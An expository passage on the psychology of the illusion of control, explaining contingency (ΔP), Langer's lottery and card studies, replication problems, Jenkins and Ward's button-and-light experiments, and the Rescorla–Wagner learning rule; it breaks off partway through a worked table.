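# How well people judge their own influence over events, and what experiments on illusory control show

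## How influence over events is defined and measured

People often have to judge how much an outcome depends on what they do. A patient takes a tablet and feels better the next day, or a commuter presses the "close" button in a lift and the doors shut. In both cases, the outcome might have happened anyway. Psychologists have run experiments on such judgments since the 1960s. They call the best-known error the *illusion of control*, which means overestimating one's influence over an outcome, including when one has none. People can also miss influence that they do have.

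Measuring how much influence a person really had is harder than it looks, and so is asking people about it in words they understand the same way the researcher does. A researcher must do both before calling any of these judgments wrong.

### The four cases and ΔP

To judge whether a tablet helps with headaches, one has to know both how often headaches go away after taking it and how often they go away without it. With one action and one outcome, each occasion falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the action was taken and whether the outcome occurred. The numbers in brackets describe an imaginary patient over fifteen headaches.

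| | Headache goes (outcome) | Headache stays (no outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a tablet (acts) | a (8) | b (2) |
| Takes none (does not act) | c (4) | d (1) |

Cell a holds the *coincidences*, the occasions on which the person acts and the outcome occurs, whether or not the action caused it. *Contingency* is the degree to which the outcome depends on the action, and its usual measure is ΔP ("delta P"), the probability of the outcome when one acts minus its probability when one does not:

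ΔP = a/(a+b) − c/(c+d)

A value of +1 means the outcome always follows the action and never occurs without it. At −1, the action completely prevents the outcome.

The patient's numbers come from *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes* (Jenkins and Ward, 1965), which used them for eye colour and hair colour. Her headache went on 8 of the 10 occasions when she took a tablet and on 4 of the 5 when she did not, so ΔP = 8/10 − 4/5 = 0. Nine cases still seem to confirm that the tablet works, because eight times she took it and the headache went, and once she went without and the headache stayed. The other six seem to count against it. She took tablets often and her headaches usually went, so the two would often coincide even if they were unrelated. In that case one would expect 15 × 10/15 × 12/15 = 8 coincidences, which is the number she had.

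The intuitive count goes wrong because it compares the sums a + d and b + c, while the sign of ΔP depends on which of the products ad and bc is larger (here 8 × 1 and 2 × 4, which are equal). Counting does work when a person acts on exactly half of the occasions, because the number of confirming cases minus the number of disconfirming ones, divided by the total, then equals ΔP. Someone who wants to rely on counting therefore has to act about half the time.

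When ΔP is zero, the situation is called a *null contingency*. It can occur with any *outcome rate*, the overall frequency of the wanted outcome. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, give the example of a disease from which 80% of patients recover with a pill and 80% without it. The pill makes no difference, but a person who takes it will still see many recoveries.

Where the action does make a difference, the outcome rate also depends on the *action rate*, the share of occasions on which the person acts. Hannah, Allan and Siegel (2007), in *The consequences of surrendering a degree of freedom to the participant*, prove the relation:

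outcome rate = ΔP × action rate + probability of the outcome without the action

Suppose the outcome occurs 25% of the time when a person does not act, and ΔP is 0.5, so it occurs 75% of the time when they do. Someone who acts half the time gets the outcome 50% of the time, and someone who always acts gets it 75% of the time. An experimenter who lets people act as they please therefore cannot fix both the contingency and the success rate. The exception is a null contingency (ΔP = 0), where the success rate does not depend on how often people act.

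### Games of chance and runs of trials

One kind of experiment, which goes back to the psychologist Ellen Langer, asks people how confident they are of winning a game of chance. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective probability warrants. Her best-known study measured that expectation indirectly, by the price people wanted for a lottery ticket. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion* that a person may hold on to a ticket she picked because she likes the picture on it, or because she dreads the regret of seeing it win for someone else, without thinking it more likely to win.

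Later experimenters ask more directly. Klusowski and her colleagues either asked people "How likely do you feel you are to win this lottery?" on a nine-point scale, or gave them 50 cents and let them bet any amount of it on a number from one to six. In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) told about 3,000 people that one of three boxes held a dollar, that chance alone had decided which, and that each box was equally likely. Participants then gave the chance that each box held the dollar as a percentage. The correct answer is a third for each box, and the researchers counted anything outside 33–34% as an error.

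In the other kind of experiment, people complete a run of trials and then rate how much control they had. Jenkins and Ward's participants completed 60 trials per problem. On each trial they pressed one of two buttons and saw one of two lights, and after the last they rated their control on a scale from 0 (no control) to 100 (complete control). Participants always pressed a button, so ΔP in the monograph is the absolute difference between the outcome probabilities for the two buttons and runs only from 0 to 1. Most later researchers have people choose between acting and doing nothing. The version that Hannah and colleagues used has 40 trials. On each, a button appears under a picture of a light bulb, the participant has three seconds to click it or leave it, and the bulb then lights up or stays dark.

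The cover story is often medical. The participant plays a doctor who meets a series of fictitious patients, decides whether to give each one a drug, sees whether the patient recovers, and finally rates the drug from 0 to 100. Matute and colleagues put the usual length at 40 to 50 patients. The stated goal can matter, because participants trying to find out whether the drug works have a reason to leave some patients untreated that participants trying to heal them do not. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (2024), high-school students had to determine whether the drug worked. In *Reducing the causal illusion* (2025), participants had to heal as many of 30 patients as they could within a budget.

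Lottery experiments and the drug task test different things, so a result from one does not necessarily apply to the other. In a lottery, the player is told the odds and has no series of events to learn from, so a mistaken expectation must come from beliefs she already held or from some feature of the situation, such as having chosen the ticket. In the drug task, participants have almost no information except a series of events, so the task can show how people learn from evidence, whether correctly or not.

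Participants in the *active* form of the trial task decide when to act, while those in the *passive* form watch a sequence fixed by the experimenter. To test whether acting in person changes a judgment, researchers pair each active participant with a *yoked observer*, who watches the same actions and outcomes. Because both see the same evidence, it cannot explain a difference between their ratings. Jenkins and Ward seated the observer at a duplicate display, out of sight of the active participant.

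### What people mean by control

Suppose a light comes on in 30 of 40 trials, equally often whether or not the participant presses the button, and she rates her control at 75 out of 100. Her rating is mistaken only if she means that three quarters of what happened depended on her. She may instead mean that success is likely or that she mostly got what she wanted, both of which are true.

Jenkins and Ward worried that participants might understand "control" differently, even though they had defined it as the ability to produce either outcome at will and had said that zero might be the right answer. In a second experiment they added questions that avoid the word, asking how often in another 60 trials participants could produce one outcome if they tried, and how often they could produce the other if they tried for that instead. Someone who answers 48 and 12 expects the first outcome 48 times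 whichever one she aims for, which amounts to claiming no influence. Participants' answers to these questions were not reliably related to their control ratings. Some participants also spoke of controlling only one of the two lights, which makes no sense if control means contingency, because an action that makes one of two outcomes more probable makes the other less probable by the same amount.

Ratings of control reflect more than how often people remember succeeding. In *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* (2013), participants rated their control highest when successes became more frequent during the task, but their estimates of how often they had succeeded did not differ between conditions.

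Langer's definition concerns the probability of success, whereas ΔP measures how much the outcome depends on the action. In a fair lottery, people who overestimate one usually overestimate the other, because those who expect better than the stated odds usually believe their own ticket is special. When an outcome is frequent for reasons that have nothing to do with the person, high confidence is correct, but a high rating of control, taken literally, is an error.

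### Calibration

Most of these experiments use null contingencies, where the correct rating of control is zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants can err only upward, so even careless answers raise the average. Some researchers use a wider scale. In *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, Msetfi, Kornbrot and colleagues (2015) had participants rate their control from −100 ("totally prevent") to +100, which at least allows errors in both directions.

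Researchers also need to measure *calibration*, the match between judged and actual influence across the whole range from none to complete, because a wider scale cannot show how people judge their influence when they have a lot of it. Suppose a person rates her control at 30 when it is actually 0, at 50 when it is 50, and at 70 when it is 100. A test only at zero would suggest that she generally overestimates her control, but across the whole range she overestimates low control, underestimates high control, and has no overall bias. For this reason, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, studied situations in which people have control as well as the usual ones in which they have little or none.

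In a related method, participants experience a mix of events, some of which they caused, and judge each one. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024), in *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, had people answer "I did it" or "I didn't do it" after gains and losses of points. The answers provide separate measures of how well people tell the two kinds of event apart and how strongly they favour one answer regardless of what happened. Participants answered correctly on about 80% of trials but were still biased towards "I did it". A single rating after a null contingency cannot separate poor discrimination from this kind of bias.

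### Programmed and experienced contingency

When the experimenter sets a computer to light the bulb with the same probability whether or not the participant clicks, the *programmed* contingency is zero. The *experienced* contingency is the ΔP of the trials the participant actually went through, and it may not be zero. Yarritu and Matute (2015) explain in *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* that people who act freely create part of their own sample. A participant who clicks frequently gets many trials in cells a and b and few in c and d.

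Suppose the bulb has a 50% chance of lighting on each trial whether or not a participant clicks, and she clicks on 36 of 40 trials. Only four trials then show her what happens without a click. The chance that the bulb lights at most once in those four is 5 in 16. If that happens, and the bulb lights on 18 of the 36 trials with a click, her experienced ΔP is at least 0.25. A ΔP that large would be much less likely if she clicked on only 20 trials. If she clicks on every trial, c and d are both zero, so the second half of the formula is zero divided by zero and her experienced ΔP is undefined.

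Hannah and colleagues measured this spread by simulating a thousand 40-trial sessions for each combination of settings, with action rates from 10% to 90%. On average the experienced ΔP matched the programmed one, but it varied considerably from run to run. Under a null contingency, it varied least when the simulated participant acted on half the trials. Few of the active studies they looked at reported experienced values, and those that did gave only averages. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* (2018) later reported an average experienced ΔP of 0.04 against a programmed zero, with participants pressing on 58% of the trials they attended to. Even with an average near zero, some participants may have seen a fair amount of apparent control.

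Whether a judgment of control counts as an illusion depends on whether it is compared with the experimenter's program or with what the participant experienced. The experimenter knows the program, but *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (Yon, Bunce and Press, 2020) stresses that participants can usually go only by the correlations they experience, some of which arise by chance. If the program gives no control but a run happens to produce a ΔP of 0.25, a participant who reports moderate control is wrong about the program but may have accurately judged the events she saw.

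### Limits of ΔP as a standard

Chance can still affect ΔP when it is calculated from the trials a person experienced instead of the programmed probabilities. ΔP is the difference between two proportions and does not reflect how many trials they are based on. A sensible judge would trust a difference of 0.25 more if it came from 400 trials than from 40, and would also consider what she already knew about buttons and bulbs.

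Outside the laboratory, hidden common causes can also distort ΔP. A patient who takes a painkiller only on her worst days may be in pain more often after a tablet than on days without one. Her ΔP is then negative even if the drug helps, because the severity of the attack affects both whether she takes it and how she feels later. Random assignment removes this problem, and a participant who suspects that sicker patients got the drug could in principle defend a high rating even when ΔP is zero. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that this suspicion explains the usual results. Participants who learned that chance had decided who got the drug rated it at about 55 out of 100 on average, compared with about 53 among those who did not.

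The last difficulty is deciding what counts as an occasion. Jenkins and Ward noticed that their table left out the time between trials, when nothing is pressed and nothing lights up. In some experiments people may press whenever they like, so there are no marked trials and the researcher has to decide how to divide up the time. Even with marked trials, the choice has large effects. Msetfi and colleagues had participants press the spacebar, or not, to make a computer ping, over 40 trials with two-second gaps between them. In their high-rate null contingency, a person who presses half the time has a = 15, b = 5, c = 15, d = 5, and ΔP is zero. If she counts one gap per trial as another occasion with no press and no ping, d rises to 45, the probability of a ping without pressing falls to 15/60, and ΔP becomes 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In the low-rate version, where the ping comes on a quarter of trials,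 the same recount gives a ΔP of only about 0.17. A participant who counts the gaps therefore has reason to report more control when pings are frequent, even though the experimenter regards both conditions as equally uncontrollable.

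## The view that people mistake chance for skill

Some craps players throw the dice hard when they need a high number. Langer acknowledged early observations of this habit when she put forward the best-known explanation of illusory control, according to Clark and Wohl (2021) in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*. A person's actions cause the result in a task of skill but not in a task of chance. Langer proposed that people confuse the two when a game of chance has features that usually go with skill: competition, choice, familiarity and involvement.

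The confusion is understandable, because these four features do matter in most of life. A tennis player does better against a weak opponent, with a racket she picked herself, using strokes she has practised, and when she makes an effort. Many gambling games, including poker, blackjack and sports betting, also mix skill with luck, so a player who overrates her skill at them is exaggerating an influence she really has. Someone who takes the four features as signs of influence will therefore often be right, and will go wrong mainly where skill has no effect, as in a lottery.

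People can make this mistake even when they know a game is random. Chodzyńska and Polak (2020), in *Information about objective probability of a lottery and the illusion of control*, cite gambling research in which 90% of participants called a game completely random when asked in a neutral setting, but 70% attributed its results to strategy while they were playing. Langer had expected the illusion to fade whenever something drew attention back to chance, and called such reminders "intrusions of reality".

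### Langer's six studies

In the first study, 36 men each played a card game against an opponent who was secretly working for the experimenter. Both drew from an ordinary pack, and the higher card won. Some of the men faced a confident, well-dressed opponent, while the others faced an awkward one with a nervous twitch and a jacket too small for him. The men could bet up to 25 cents on each of four rounds. *The multidimensionality of illusory judgments* (Presson, 1997) reports that they bet more on average against the nervous opponent, although his nerves could not affect the card he drew. This fits the view that people mistake chance for skill, but some of the men may have bet less against the confident opponent because he intimidated them.

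In the second study, office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player on it. Of these workers, 27 chose their ticket, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a ticket matched to one a chooser had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96. Besides the problems of liking and regret described earlier, the study has a statistical problem. Asking prices in such studies differ greatly from person to person, so a few very high prices can pull the averages far apart in groups this small.

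The third study varied familiarity as well as choice. People either chose or received one of 26 tickets, which were marked with either letters of the alphabet or strange symbols. Two days before the draw, an experimenter phoned each of them and offered to swap their ticket for one in another lottery, where the chance of winning was 1 in 21. Swapping would have improved their chances by nearly a quarter. People were less willing to swap a ticket if they had chosen it or if it had a letter on it.

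In the fourth study, people played an unfamiliar game of chance with or without practice, and either in person or through a proxy. In the fifth, Langer asked lottery ticket holders at a racetrack, at different times, how confident they were. She reported that confidence matched her prediction in both studies.

Participants in the sixth study did not choose their tickets. Each had a three-digit number, and learned either one digit a day for three days or all three digits at once. On the day of the draw, they could exchange their ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Among those who had learned their number gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of those who had learned it all at once. They were also more confident that their number would come up. Thinking about a ticket for three days might make people attached to it, which would explain why they kept it,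 but attachment does not obviously explain their higher confidence, so this study is better evidence for Langer's theory than the asking prices are.

Camille Wortman reported a similar effect in 1975 using marbles, which gave people little to become attached to. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995) describe her procedure in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*. Participants knew which of two marbles, one red and one blue, stood for an attractive prize and which for an unattractive one. Either the participant or the experimenter then drew a marble from a coffee can without looking. Participants who drew for themselves felt they had more influence over the colour. Wortman measured judgments of influence, so fondness for one's own ticket cannot explain the result.

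In an experiment on telepathy, skill cues also raised people's confidence, while their scores stayed at chance. *Belief in the paranormal* contains a fair objection to counting this as a confusion of chance with skill. Someone who mistakenly believes in telepathy considers guessing another person's thoughts a skill, so she can reasonably expect practice or involvement to help.

### Early wins

In another experiment, published in 1975 as "Heads I win, tails it's chance", Langer and Jane Roth asked participants to guess the results of 30 coin tosses. They rigged the feedback so that everyone was told of 15 correct guesses, but these came mostly in the first half for some participants, mostly in the second half for others, and evenly throughout for the rest. Langer and Roth expected the early winners to mistake their luck for skill. They argued that a run of successes looks like ability, and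 that people decide early what sort of task they are facing and then disregard evidence that does not fit.

The early winners rated their ability higher and remembered more successes. On average, they predicted that they would guess 54 of another 100 tosses correctly, compared with 51 in the evenly spread group and 49 among the late winners. Of all participants, 40% thought that they would improve with practice, and 25% thought that distraction would make them do worse. Both beliefs make sense only if a person can be good at guessing coin tosses, so these answers are some of the most direct evidence that people were thinking in terms of skill.

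The size of the error is less certain. Langer's definition requires comparing people's estimates with the objective probability, but Presson notes that Langer only compared groups with one another. Langer and Roth did not report whether the estimate of 54 differed reliably from the 50 that anyone should expect. In a 1980 replication by Sweeney, Benassi and Drevno, early winners again gave higher estimates than late winners, but the early winners' average was not reliably above 50, while the late winners' average was reliably below it. Much of the difference may therefore come from people whom early losses had discouraged. They too seem to have treated guessing as a skill, but one they lacked, so the result fits a confusion of chance with skill better than a general tendency to overrate oneself.

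Eben and colleagues repeated the experiment online in two studies in 2022. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry for the original, *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, lists the first study as successful, with a smaller effect than the researchers had expected. It lists the second as mixed, but participants who won early again rated their ability higher than the others did. This makes the finding about rated ability one of the better-supported results in this line of research.

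However, early wins do not always have this effect. In *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, ratings of control were highest when successes became more frequent over time. The skill explanation can accommodate this, since people improve as they learn a skill. But if both a strong start and steady improvement look like skill, the theory makes no firm prediction unless its defenders specify in advance which pattern people will expect in a given task.

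### Self-esteem and the control heuristic

Langer and Roth argued that people treat a coin toss as a test of ability because they want to see themselves as the cause of their successes. They therefore seize on any cue that lets them take credit, and blame their failures on circumstances. The paper's title, "Heads I Win, Tails It's Chance," summarizes this pattern. The idea draws on older theories of motivation. Alfred Adler thought that people strive to overcome the feelings of inferiority and helplessness they had as infants, and Robert White thought that they enjoy mastering their surroundings for its own sake.

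The discouraged participants in the 1980 replication are hard to explain on this account. If people protect their self-esteem by blaming failure on chance, those who lost early should have concluded that the coin was random and expected about 50 successes. Instead they expected fewer, as if they blamed themselves for the losses.

In 1998, Suzanne Thompson and her colleagues suggested that people estimate their control with a *control heuristic*, a rule of thumb based on whether they intended the outcome and whether they see a connection between it and what they did. This would explain illusory control without requiring people to flatter themselves. If a player wants a six, throws the die and immediately gets one, both conditions are met, so she feels that she had some control. The same rule works well when she flips a switch and the light comes on. It fails with the die because a six was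 just as likely whatever she intended, and the rule doesn't account for how often sixes come up when she wants a different number.

The heuristic can also explain when the illusion should be strong. According to Thompson's 1999 review, *Illusions of Control*, the illusion is especially likely when people know beforehand which outcome they want and when the situation draws attention to success. A person who learns only after the throw which number wins cannot have intended it. If she thinks mainly about her wins, she is thinking of the times when the outcome matched her intention. Thompson also includes a motive, the need for control, among the influences on the illusion.

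Chodzyńska and Polak tested whether people use something like this heuristic to judge their chances of winning. They had 120 Polish students choose one of 25 cards, after which a computer picked the winning card. Before the draw, the students moved a slider from 0% to 100% to show how much they believed they would win. Half of them had seen a line of bold red text with the true probability, 4%. The average was 40% without that line and 22% with it. The researchers reasoned that if people already knew the odds and merely added something for their own skill or luck, a reminder should have made no difference. Since it did, they concluded that students without the reminder had judged from a feeling of control.

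The experiment is not enough to support that conclusion. Every student chose a card, so there was no comparison group to show whether choosing raised the estimates. Many students may not have used the slider to state a probability. When the researchers later asked for the objective chance that someone would win, the average answer was 22% without the red line and almost 10% with it, even though the correct figure had been on the screen. Some of the 40% may reflect hope or difficulty with percentages.

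Familiarity made no difference in this experiment. One set of cards bore letters and the other runes, and the average was about 30% for one set and 31% for the other. Chodzyńska and Polak wondered whether the letters had to form a complete alphabet, as they had in Langer's study, so they ran a second experiment with all 32 letters of the Polish alphabet. Familiarity again had no effect. The two results can both be right, because Chodzyńska and Polak measured expectations and Langer measured willingness to swap. If they are, familiarity may have made people fonder of their tickets without making them more confident.

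### When somebody else acts

Gamblers sometimes ask a lucky friend to throw the dice, though they should want to play for themselves if they feel in control because they are exercising a skill. Michael Wohl and Michael Enzle called this *illusion of control by proxy*, an attempt to gain control by handing it to someone more capable or luckier. *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery* (Polak, Stasiuk and Chodzyńska, 2023) describes three experiments in which each participant met a stranger who secretly worked with the researchers. In one version, the stranger claimed to have touched a famous lucky coin in the Hockey Hall of Fame and to have won every bet since. In another, he said that he tended to win whatever he played. Participants could then pick a lottery ticket or spin a virtual roulette wheel themselves, or let him do it, and would keep any winnings either way. Many let him play when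 he had claimed to be lucky, but few did otherwise.

Wohl and Enzle had already offered an answer to this difficulty in *The deployment of personal luck* (2002). They divided the illusion into two errors. A person first thinks a chance event can be controlled, and then believes that she has an ability to control it. Langer had assumed that this ability would be an ordinary skill, but it could also be luck, if people think of luck as a lasting personal quality that some have more of than others. In their first study, participants who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier as well as more likely to win. In further studies, participants behaved as though their luck could pass to a wheel of fortune by contact. On this account, asking a lucky friend to throw the dice is like asking a good player to take a penalty. It would also explain why an ordinary stranger was of little use.

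The experiments with the lucky stranger have a weakness, though. Polak and colleagues suspected that some participants had handed control to him out of curiosity, to test his claim that he could not lose. They ran three experiments with 249 people, using more believable descriptions of the people who could be given control. Participants needed three lottery numbers and could get them from one of the people described or from a random number generator. They avoided people with only negative qualities and people who were kind but incompetent, but had no preference between people with good qualities and the generator.

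So participants did not prefer lucky or capable substitutes, which is the part of the effect that matters most to Wohl and Enzle's answer. Their avoidance of unlucky people is weaker evidence than it seems, because every option had the same chance of winning and they lost nothing by turning an unlucky person down. A participant might do so out of mild distaste, without believing that the unlucky person could make her numbers less likely to win.

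*An illusion of unfairness in random coin flips* gives better evidence that people attribute influence to others. It reports eleven experiments in which 5,925 people competed with another participant over who would get a good or bad outcome. In the first two, according to The Psychologist, a coin toss was supposed to decide who would get snacks for correct answers in a learning task and who would have to put a hand in ice water for wrong ones. Losers thought the process less fair, and liked their opponent less, if the opponent had called and tossed the coin. Winners who had tossed the coin themselves also thought the process less fair, and felt guiltier. The paper attributes these reactions partly to a sense that whoever tosses the coin has some control. The winners' guilt is hard to explain as protection of self-esteem. The control heuristic explains it more easily, since these winners wanted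 to win, tossed the coin and won.

### Failures to reproduce the effects

Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec made some of the earliest attempts to apply Langer's ideas to gambling. They had people bet on coin tosses and dice but, as Clark and Wohl recount, struggled to reproduce her effects on confidence and betting. A study of regular gamblers, who should have been especially prone to the illusion, was inconclusive. But when the researchers talked to participants afterwards, they heard many misunderstandings about chance. They then asked experienced gamblers to think aloud while playing a real slot machine or roulette, and classed most of the thoughts they heard as irrational or erroneous. These recordings show that players talk as if they had influence, but not whether choice or involvement causes them to believe it, which the earlier experiments had been designed to test.

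The difference in asking prices was also hard to reproduce. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), pointed to a 1995 paper by Anton Kühberger and colleagues that reported four failed attempts to reproduce the effect of choosing a ticket. Kühberger's group called the effect "highly volatile" and suspected that other failures had gone unpublished. Nichols and colleagues, who had obtained the effect, replied that unpublished successes were just as likely, and that Austrian participants might differ from American ones. Klusowski and colleagues later found little sign of the effect in a far larger retest. Clark and Wohl answer that choice was only one of several influences, and that people who play their children's birthdays already believe those numbers are special.

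Langer's defenders can also appeal to her idea that intrusions of reality weaken the illusion. In a 1996 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Presson and Victor Benassi found smaller effects when researchers asked people directly about their control than when they inferred people's beliefs from other behaviour. A direct question may remind people that the game is random, so that the illusion fades as they answer. But the same result would appear if prices and refusals to swap partly measured regret or attachment. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need an indirect measure that regret and attachment cannot affect. The bets in the card game come closer to that than the ticket prices do.

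Presson also asked whether the various experiments measure the same thing. He had 91 women guess coin tosses, try to influence a die by thought, and judge whether pressing a telegraph key made a light come on. If a single confusion of chance with skill caused all the errors, women who overrated themselves on one task should have tended to do so on the others. Instead, the judgments fell into two groups, one for the coin and die and one for the key and light. He found the same division with 182 more women and two additional tasks. Differences in the questions' wording may have contributed to it. But the key-and-light task also had the women learn from a series of presses and flashes, without an opponent to assess or a lottery ticket to choose.

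## The view that coincidences teach people false control

The women in Presson's study could find out whether the telegraph key worked only by pressing it and watching the light. People in that position can misjudge their control without mistaking chance for skill, because a frequent outcome will often follow an action that does nothing to produce it. Anyone who learns from such coincidences may come to believe that the action works.

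Jenkins and Ward describe a 1961 experiment in which Bruner and Revusky gave people several telegraph keys. Pressing one key earned a reward at certain times, and the others did nothing. Between rewards, people began pressing the useless keys in regular patterns, and they later said the whole pattern was necessary. As long as they kept to the pattern, each reward seemed to confirm it.

### Jenkins and Ward's five problems

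Jenkins and Ward's first experiment, published in 1965, remains the classic demonstration that people judge control by how often they succeed. College graduates who worked for a telephone company took part in pairs, with one pressing the buttons and the other watching, and 23 pairs provided usable results. Each pair went through five problems of 60 trials each and rated the active member's control after each problem. In ten pairs, the active member had to make a light marked "score" appear as often as possible. In the other 13, the active member had to learn to produce either a circle or a square at will, and declared the intended shape before each trial.

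The table shows how likely the "score" light (or the circle) was after each button, followed by the median ratings of control out of 100.

| After one button | After the other | ΔP | Trying to score | Watching someone score | Trying to produce either shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 72.5 | 80 | 50 |
| 13% | 13% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.3 | 55 | 70 | 40 |
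| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 55 | 70 | 65 |

The scorers gave their highest rating to a problem in which the buttons made no difference. They gave the same rating when ΔP was 0.3 as when it was 0.6. Across all participants and problems, ratings correlated 0.70 with the number of successes. After the researchers controlled for successes, the correlation between ratings and the contingency people had experienced averaged only 0.13, which was not reliably different from zero.

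The third row shows most clearly that people's ratings of their control depended on how often they succeeded. The circle appeared on only 8 of the 60 trials and the square on the other 52, whatever anyone pressed. Scorers faced the same odds, succeeded 8 times and reported no control. But people who could choose which shape to try for tended to choose the square, so they got the shape they wanted on 39 trials on average, and their median rating was 55. They predicted the square well and seem to have mistaken this for producing it.

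People did not have to act to make the mistake, since observers' ratings followed successes almost as closely as the ratings of those pressing the buttons. Later drug experiments with yoked observers tested this more thoroughly. Poor memory does not explain the mistake either, because half of the participants kept some written record of the trials, and their ratings followed successes at least as closely as everyone else's.

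The participants had learned something about the contingency, although their ratings did not show it. When ΔP was 0.6, the scorers pressed the better button on about 45 of the 60 trials, where chance would give 30.

### Two attempts to get better answers

In their second experiment, with 32 students, Jenkins and Ward added the questions mentioned earlier, which avoid the word "control". Half of the students estimated how often they could produce each outcome if they tried. The others estimated how often they could produce the outcome they were best at, and how often a player who chose buttons by tossing a coin would produce it. The gap between the two estimates shows how much difference a person thinks her choices make.

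These answers were no better than the ratings. Only 18 of the 32 students claimed more influence, on average, in the problems where they had some than in those where they had none, and guessing would have produced about 16. The students also judged three imaginary problems from a finished table of counts, so they had nothing to remember and no pattern of presses to believe in. Those in the scoring task gave a median rating of 77 to a problem with 48 successes and a ΔP of 0, but only 35 to one with 35 successes and a ΔP of 0.5.

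In the third experiment, 24 students first worked through two examples and saw the right answers marked on a scale. The buttons had a strong effect in the first example, marked at 80, and no effect in the second, marked at 0. For 16 of the students, people succeed about as often in the second example as in the first, so the students could see that success was a poor guide to the buttons' effect.

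The lesson partly worked, because it weakened the link between students' ratings and their successes. On the test problems, ratings correlated 0.77 with successes in the group whose examples did not separate success from control, but 0.18 and 0.38 in the two groups whose examples did. The ratings did not follow contingency instead, since their correlations with it were only 0.01 and 0.25. With eight students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but it gives no sign that the students already understood contingency and only needed clearer instruction.

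Jenkins and Ward suspected that people compare their successes with how many they would expect without control, and that many people would expect none. This expectation is sensible in ordinary life, where lamps rarely come on by themselves, but it leads a person to credit herself with every success. The researchers also asked all 102 participants about someone who always made the same response and always got the same outcome. ΔP is undefined in this case, but 49 participants said that the person had complete control and only eight said that she had none.

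If this explanation is right, changing people's expectations should change the illusion. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* reports two experiments in which people first learned to expect an outcome to be common or rare, and then judged a cause that had no effect on it. Expecting a common outcome weakened the illusion, and expecting a rare one strengthened it.

### Outcome rate, action rate and coincidences

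Later researchers repeated the comparison between frequent and infrequent outcomes many times, usually with a single action that people could choose whether to take. Matute and colleagues report that when an action makes no difference, people consistently rate it as more effective if the outcome occurs on, say, 75% of trials than if it occurs on 25%. They suggest that this helps explain why alternative medicine is popular for back pain, which often goes away by itself, and less popular for conditions that rarely do.

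The action rate has a similar effect. With the same outcome rate, people rate a useless drug as more effective if 75% of patients take it than if 25% do, and the difference is larger when recoveries are common. Both rates affect the number of coincidences. If 36 of 48 patients take the drug, and three quarters recover whether or not they take it, 27 of the 48 cases are recoveries after treatment. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2024) describes an earlier study with these numbers, in which 3% of participants gave the correct rating of zero and 87% gave 50 or more out of 100.

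Some of the measured illusion comes from using a one-sided rating scale. In *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2023), Ng, Lee and Lovibond showed 119 people a light and an electric shock that were both frequent but unrelated. The average rating was 57 on a scale from 0 to 100 and 39 on a scale from −100 to 100. The one-sided scale exaggerated the illusion, but most of it remained on the two-sided scale.

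Intuitively counting confirming and disconfirming cases, which made the headache tablet look effective, would by itself make people's judgments depend on how often they act. Confirming cases outnumber disconfirming ones 30 to 18 when 36 of the 48 patients take the drug, and the numbers reverse when only 12 do. But people must do more than count cases this way, because they still reported some control when confirming and disconfirming cases were about equal. This happened when each of Jenkins and Ward's two outcomes occurred half the time whichever button people pressed.

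The most likely source of the bias is therefore the extra weight that people give to coincidences, where the action and the outcome occur together. In a 1963 experiment, Jan Smedslund had nurses judge from a series of cards whether a symptom and a diagnosis were connected. The number who saw a connection depended on how often the two appeared together, not on the actual contingency. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2019) summarises a later meta-analysis that estimated how much weight people give to each of the four kinds of case. Coincidences counted most, followed by actions without the outcome, then outcomes without the action. Cases with neither counted least, although calculating ΔP requires them as much as the others.

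### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

These weights describe what people do but don't explain it. One explanation is that judging a cause is a form of conditioning. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a tone comes before food. Other psychologists later applied the rule to people. In the strongest form of this explanation, a causal judgment reflects "no more than the strength of the relevant association" in the mind between cause and effect (David Shanks and Anthony Dickinson, 1987, quoted in Buehner, 2003).

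According to the rule, people learn from surprise. On each trial, the strengths of everything present add up to an expectation of the outcome. The difference between what happens and what the person expected then changes each of those strengths:

change in strength = learning rate × (what happened − what was expected)

"What happened" is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if not. The action and the background each have a strength. The background is everything else that is present on every trial, such as the room or the disease, so its strength is updated every time. The action's strength is updated only on trials when the person acts. Matute and colleagues ran a simulation with learning rates that come to 0.24 for the action and 0.08 for the background. The action's strength changes faster because the action is more noticeable. With those rates and both strengths starting at zero, four trials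 might go as follows.

| Trial | Expected | Surprise | Action's strength afterwards | Background's strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts, outcome occurs | 0 | +1 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 2. Acts, outcome occurs | 0.32 | +0.68 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 3. Acts, no outcome | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 4. Does not act, outcome occurs | 0.09 | +0.91 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

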